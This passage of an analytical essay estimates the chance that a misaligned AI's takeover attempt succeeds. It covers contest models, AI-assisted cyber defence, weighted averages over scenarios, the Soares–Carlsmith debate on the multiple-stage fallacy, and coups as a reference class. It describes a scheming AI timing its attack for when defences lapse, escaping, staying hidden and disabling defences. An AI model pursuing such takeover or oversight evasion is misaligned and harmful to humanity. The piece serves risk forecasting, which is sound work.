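The contest success function from the discussion of superhuman intelligence can show how these problems affect the outcome. Suppose m is 3 and the attacker's strength is 2. The attacker wins against defenders with a strength of 1 with probability 2³ / (2³ + 1³), or 89%. This falls to 50% if aligned AI doubles the defenders' strength to 2, and to 11% if it raises their strength to 4.

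The safety tax could matter a lot when the two sides are closely matched. If it reduced the defenders' strength from 2 to 1.6, a loss of 20%, the attacker's chance would rise from 50% to 66%. A 5% loss would raise it only to 54%.

The third column of the table shows the result if there is a 50% chance that the help is missing when the attack comes, perhaps because people deployed it too late.

| Defenders' strength with help | Help always works | Help is missing half the time | Help joins the attacker half the time |
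|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no aligned AI) | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 11% | 50% | 55% |

In the last column, the defenders' AI isn't aligned and joins the attacker, taking its strength with it. If people had relied on the AI to raise their strength from 1 to 4, its defection would leave them with 1 and give the attacker 5, so the attacker would have a 99% chance of winning.

Suppose help quadruples the defenders' strength but is missing half the time. The attacker's chance of success is 11% when the help is there and 89% when it is missing, which averages to 50%. Help that only doubles the defenders' strength but always works gives the attacker the same 50% chance. A forecaster has to average the attacker's chances, because averaging the defenders' strengths first would give 2.5 times their unaided strength and an attacker's chance of only 34%.

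Making unreliable help even stronger does little good. If the help raised the defenders' strength to 8 instead of 4, the attacker's chance would fall only from 50% to 45%. Stronger help could never reduce that chance below 44%, because the attacker would still have an 89% chance whenever the help was missing. Keeping the defenders' strength with help at 4, but making the help available three-quarters of the time instead of half, would reduce the attacker's chance to 31%.

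All this assumes that the attacker doesn't know when help from aligned AI will be missing. A patient schemer might find out and attack only then, in which case 89% of its attempts would succeed, however strong the help was the rest of the time. Aligned AI would still make people safer by leaving fewer good opportunities to attack.

### What AI has done for defenders so far

AI has probably helped defenders most by finding flaws in software. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to the company's models, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

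Repairs may be even further behind than the earlier figures suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 open-source findings as marked fixed, or about 0.6%. From September to early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Some reports also wasted people's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 that Anthropic had published.

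VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with finding 442 of the security flaws in the public catalogue, and knew of attackers using only two of them. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, or most may not have been worth attacking, so the low count is weak evidence that Anthropic's programme has prevented much harm.

*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an explanation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of why AI may help attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, and AI can quickly check whether an attack works. A defender has to find the money for a new server, agree when to switch off the old one, and decide who takes the blame if something breaks. AI can't do much about these delays unless people give it more authority.

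The delays are becoming more dangerous. Google had already suspected attackers of using AI to work out attacks from security updates, and in November 2026 it found a tool built to do this, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

The attacker's advantage may not extend to a whole takeover attempt. A scheming AI that needed human helpers or partners would have political problems of its own, and it would have to solve them in secret. Its advantage should be greatest in the steps that depend mainly on hacking.

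Governments are considering giving defensive AI more authority. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a plan by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would do the searching, and "blue" agents would defend against attacks as they happened. The system would need reliable AI that can explain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. If it worked, it could remove some of the delays that hold defenders back, but one bad decision could affect many important systems at once.

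CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC advises organisations that use AI agents to consider how much autonomy an agent needs, limit its access, keep people in charge and have an emergency shutdown. These precautions are sensible, but an agent that needs a person's approval for every action can't respond faster than that person.

Defenders also don't fully control the AI they use. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, Anthropic now sorts defenders into three levels of access, and vetted teams can use its models with fewer safeguards. A hospital or power company that depends on such a model can therefore use it only on the developer's terms. Criminals with an open-weight model don't need anyone's permission, though their model is probably several months behind.

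That lead may protect defenders against criminals, but it offers no protection if the scheming AI is the developer's newest model. In that case, the defenders would need to have access to either an older model they could trust or one from another company before the attack began.

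## How can the factors be combined into one probability?

Most of the factors in the earlier sections matter in some takeover attempts but not in others. For example, human helpers could determine whether an early attempt succeeds, but would make little difference to an AI with its own robot factories. A forecaster can allow for this by listing the situations in which an attempt might happen, estimating the chance of success in each, and taking a weighted average.

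### A weighted average

Each situation gets a weight w, which is its share of all attempts, and a success rate s. With three situations, the formula is:

P(success | attempt) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

The weights must add up to 100%, and each attempt must belong to only one situation. The figures in this table are only an illustration.

| Situation | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Contribution to the total |
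|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Later attempt against comparable AI defenders | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Later attempt with a large lead | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| All attempts | 100% | | 32.5% |

Early attempts make up half of all attempts here but account for less than a tenth of the takeovers. More than half of the takeovers come from attempts with a large lead, which are a fifth of all attempts.

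Each weight is the share of takeover attempts made in that situation, not the share of time AI systems spend in it. The two differ because an AI that chooses its moment will try more often when its odds are good. Suppose the three situations were equally common, but AI systems attempted a takeover in 10% of cases in the first situation, 30% in the second and 90% in the third. The weights would then be 8%, 23% and 69%, and the combined probability of success would be 72%.

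Changing the original figures shows which inputs matter most. Raising the success rate of early attempts from 5% to 15% raises the total from 32.5% to 37.5%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from early attempts to attempts with a large lead instead raises the total from 32.5% to 41%. The second change has a bigger effect because the two situations' success rates are so far apart.

The range of plausible values matters too. If the success rate against comparable defenders could be from 10% to 70%, the total ranges from 23.5% to 41.5%. If attempts with a large lead could make up from 5% to 50% of all attempts, with the other two situations sharing the rest in the same proportions as before, the total ranges from 22% to 54%. On these figures, a forecaster would learn more by estimating how often an attacker would have a large lead than by refining any of the success rates.

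Other ways of dividing the situations may work better for some purposes. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) divides them by how much effort people put into preventing a takeover. Its estimates range from 7% in the most favourable situation to 75% in the least. These are estimates of overall takeover risk, so they also depend on how likely AI systems are to attempt a takeover.

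### One attempt or many

The 32.5% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but AI systems might make many. If they made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent. After a failure, people could fix the weakness that the AI used, watch similar models more closely or stop running them. But later AI systems might be more capable, and they could learn from the failure, since news reports and technical analyses of it would probably end up in their training data. The table shows how much these changes could matter over 20 attempts if the first has a 5% chance of success.

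| Effect of each failure on the next attempt's chance of success | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|
| Lowers it by a tenth | 36% |
| No effect | 64% |
| Raises it by a tenth | 96% |

A forecaster's own uncertainty also means that the attempts can't be treated as independent. Someone might give each attempt a 5% chance of success because they think it equally likely that all such attempts are hopeless and that each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then 44%, rather than the 64% that independent attempts would give, because in half the cases no number of attempts would be enough.

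Nate Soares and Joe Carlsmith disagree about how much people would learn from a failure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicts that it won't even lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, although only a handful of academics defend that research. He asks why people would do better with AI, which huge businesses would defend.

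Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought a big enough disaster would be different. He imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the whole internet. He expected this to lead to research bans, and perhaps to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares agreed that this particular disaster might change people's minds, but he doubted that many AI systems could do so much damage and still lose. Carlsmith expressed the same doubt in his reply to Aschenbrenner.

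If Soares is right, there would be few serious failures to learn from, and the learning effects in the table would matter less.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A forecaster could divide an attempt into stages and multiply their probabilities, instead of averaging over situations. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* applies this method to the whole argument for catastrophe. Soares thinks the method tends to give answers that are much too low, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

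*Multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example, the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. In 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, but Silver was wrong to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only even odds at each of the last two.

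Multiplying the stages' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have happened. But people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. They also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, and *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that they often forget there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

Soares pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of stages. Soares's own quick estimates showed a milder version of the effect, at 77% when he divided the argument into three stages and 69% when he divided it into six.

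The same thing can happen with a takeover attempt. Suppose it has five stages, such as escaping, gaining resources, staying hidden, disabling defences and keeping control, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of success. But suppose the 60% is an average of two equally likely cases, a strong AI with a 95% chance at each stage and a weak one with 25%. The strong AI would complete all five stages 77% of the time and the weak one almost never, so the overall chance of success is 39%.

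An AI that passed the first stage would probably be the strong one, so its chance of passing the second would be 80% rather than 60%. By the fifth stage, its chance of passing would be 95%.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many separate requirements. His example was someone who wins the lottery and soon afterwards gets hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying the probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance of that. He thought a forecaster should look for any factor that links the stages and make it a separate premise. He suggested that a fast takeoff or general incompetence might be such factors, but he saw little connection between how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to align. He also thought at least three premises were necessary: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is hard, and people fail.

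Carlsmith's fifth premise is that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity after doing a trillion dollars of damage. He was considering a change to this premise because he thought he might have underestimated how closely the damage and the disempowerment were linked.

Soares's objection seems stronger for the stages of a takeover attempt than for the argument as a whole. The same capability margin would help an AI escape, hide and fight, whereas how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to align may be separate questions. The weighted average follows Carlsmith's advice by first grouping attempts by that margin. A forecaster can still multiply the probabilities of the stages within each group, where the margin is less uncertain.

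### Requirements for survival

Soares also argued that survival has several requirements of its own. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Multiplying chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these requirements gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his real numbers, and used them to show that the choice of requirements can push the answer either way.

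Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that people need all three. For instance, they might survive with less than 20 years to prepare if alignment turned out to be easy.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* applies similar reasoning to Google's safety plan of April 2025, which works only if eight conditions all hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be 43%. Some conditions are easier to meet because they can be met in more than one way. For example, one holds if Google can align the AI that helps with its safety research, or if misalignment in that AI is easy to spot. Even if Google's plan failed, other companies and governments might still stop the AI from taking over.

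### One vivid scenario

It is also a mistake to base the probability on one memorable story, because a single story doesn't cover every possible attempt. In Soares's example, an AI makes tiny machines that spread silently into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. Someone with only this story in mind might give an attempt a 95% chance of success, but it describes an AI with a large lead, which is only a fifth of the attempts in the illustration above. Someone who imagines a technician unplugging a server might say 5%, but that applies to only half of the attempts.

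Detail makes a story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In a study that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, professional forecasters thought the United States was more likely to break off relations with the Soviet Union after a Soviet invasion of Poland than for any reason at all. That is impossible, because the second possibility includes the first. (The researchers gave the two questions to different groups, so nobody could see the contradiction.)

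To estimate the chance of a successful takeover from a list of possible attacks, we need to know whether the attacks could fail for the same reason. If an AI had ten independent methods of attack, each with a 10% chance of working, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one worked. But if all ten depend on the AI staying hidden while it prepares, detection could make them all fail together.

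Carlsmith asked Soares how his estimate would change in less extreme scenarios, such as a slower takeoff or an AI that couldn't easily build tiny machines. Carlsmith found it harder to describe how an AI could take over without advanced biology, nanotechnology or unlimited hacking, though he thought the biggest danger might be something nobody has thought of. Soares considered those technologies, along with direct attacks on human minds and unknown physics, easily enough to support his argument.

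They also disagreed about how common the middle cases would be. Soares pointed out that an AI that has solved 90% of the problem of designing such machines doesn't get 90% of their power. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that better ones took time to develop. The combined estimate should give more weight to attempts where the AI and its defenders are about equally capable if AI improves the way aeroplanes did, and more to attempts where one side is far stronger if AI's abilities jump at some threshold.

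### Coups as a reference class

A forecaster can check an estimate against a reference class, a group of similar events with a known success rate. No record of AI takeover attempts exists, so any reference class has to be an analogy. Coups are one of the closer analogies because the plotters, like a scheming AI, usually work for the people they plan to overthrow.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate was 51.5% in Africa and 48.3% in the Americas, which together had more than two-thirds of the attempts. The rate also varied over time, and 12 of the last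 18 attempts succeeded.

Newer figures are similar. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports 111 successful coups in Africa since 1950 and 112 "coup attempts", which are apparently the failures, so about 50% succeeded. Powell and Thyne still update their data and warned in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

The success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and, as a separate category, 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are left out and 41% if they count as failed attempts. An estimate for scheming AI also depends on whether an AI caught while still preparing counts as a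 failed attempt.

Coup attempts are rare, but that doesn't mean they usually fail. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, an average of about one per country every 25 years. It argues that plotters don't act without some assurance of success, because failure can mean prison or death. The same selection effect applies to an AI that chooses when to attempt a takeover.

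Coups aren't independent of each other either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) reports that coups tend to lead to further coups. But a failed coup in an authoritarian country often strengthens its ruler, according to the encyclopaedia article *Coup d'état*.

Even so, 50% is not a good estimate for an AI. The biggest problem is that the seven-day rule doesn't require lasting control, while a takeover has to be permanent. A coup also usually replaces the leader of one country, and officials can keep working for the new leader. An AI would have to defeat or control many governments, and might find it harder to get their staff to obey.

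Other differences favour the AI. Coup plotters are no more intelligent than the people they overthrow, so their record is little help in estimating the chances of an AI with a large lead. The coup figures are most relevant to attempts against defenders about as capable as the AI. They suggest that insiders can often win a short struggle, but not that they could keep power forever.

Other reference classes lead to different estimates. In the wars between very unequal opponents that Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied, the weaker side won about 29% of the time. Someone who used the history of humans and chimpanzees might put the AI's chances close to 100%. Choosing a reference class therefore requires much the same judgement about the AI's advantages as making an estimate without one.

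### What should change the estimate

New evidence is easier to use if a forecaster decides which input it affects. Each observation in this table should change mainly one input.

| Observation | Input it should change | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors miss most simulated attacks by the newest models | Success rate of early attempts | Raises it |
| Governments find and remove a harmless test program from thousands of computers within hours | Success rate of early attempts | Lowers it |
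| Robots can build and maintain a chip factory without people | Success rate against comparable defenders | Raises it |
| Models from different developers reliably report each other's plots in tests | Success rate against comparable defenders | Lowers it |
| A company turns out to have a private model far ahead of all its rivals | Share of attempts with a large lead | Raises it |
| Countries agree to limit AI development and can check that others comply | Share of attempts with a large lead | Lowers it |
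| Companies redeploy a dangerous model soon after an incident, with only minor changes | Chance that later attempts succeed after a failure | Raises the chance that AI systems ever succeed |

The estimate assumes that a takeover attempt occurs, so it shouldn't change in response to evidence that only suggests attempts will be rarer, such as evidence that fewer new models have misaligned aims.

A run of failed attempts could also be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose people defeated 20 early attempts in a row, and a forecaster cut the success rate of early attempts from 5% to 2%. The total in the illustration would fall only from 32.5% to 31%. If governments also responded to the failures by slowing AI development, and this moved ten percentage points of weight from attempts with a large lead to early ones, the total would fall to 22%.
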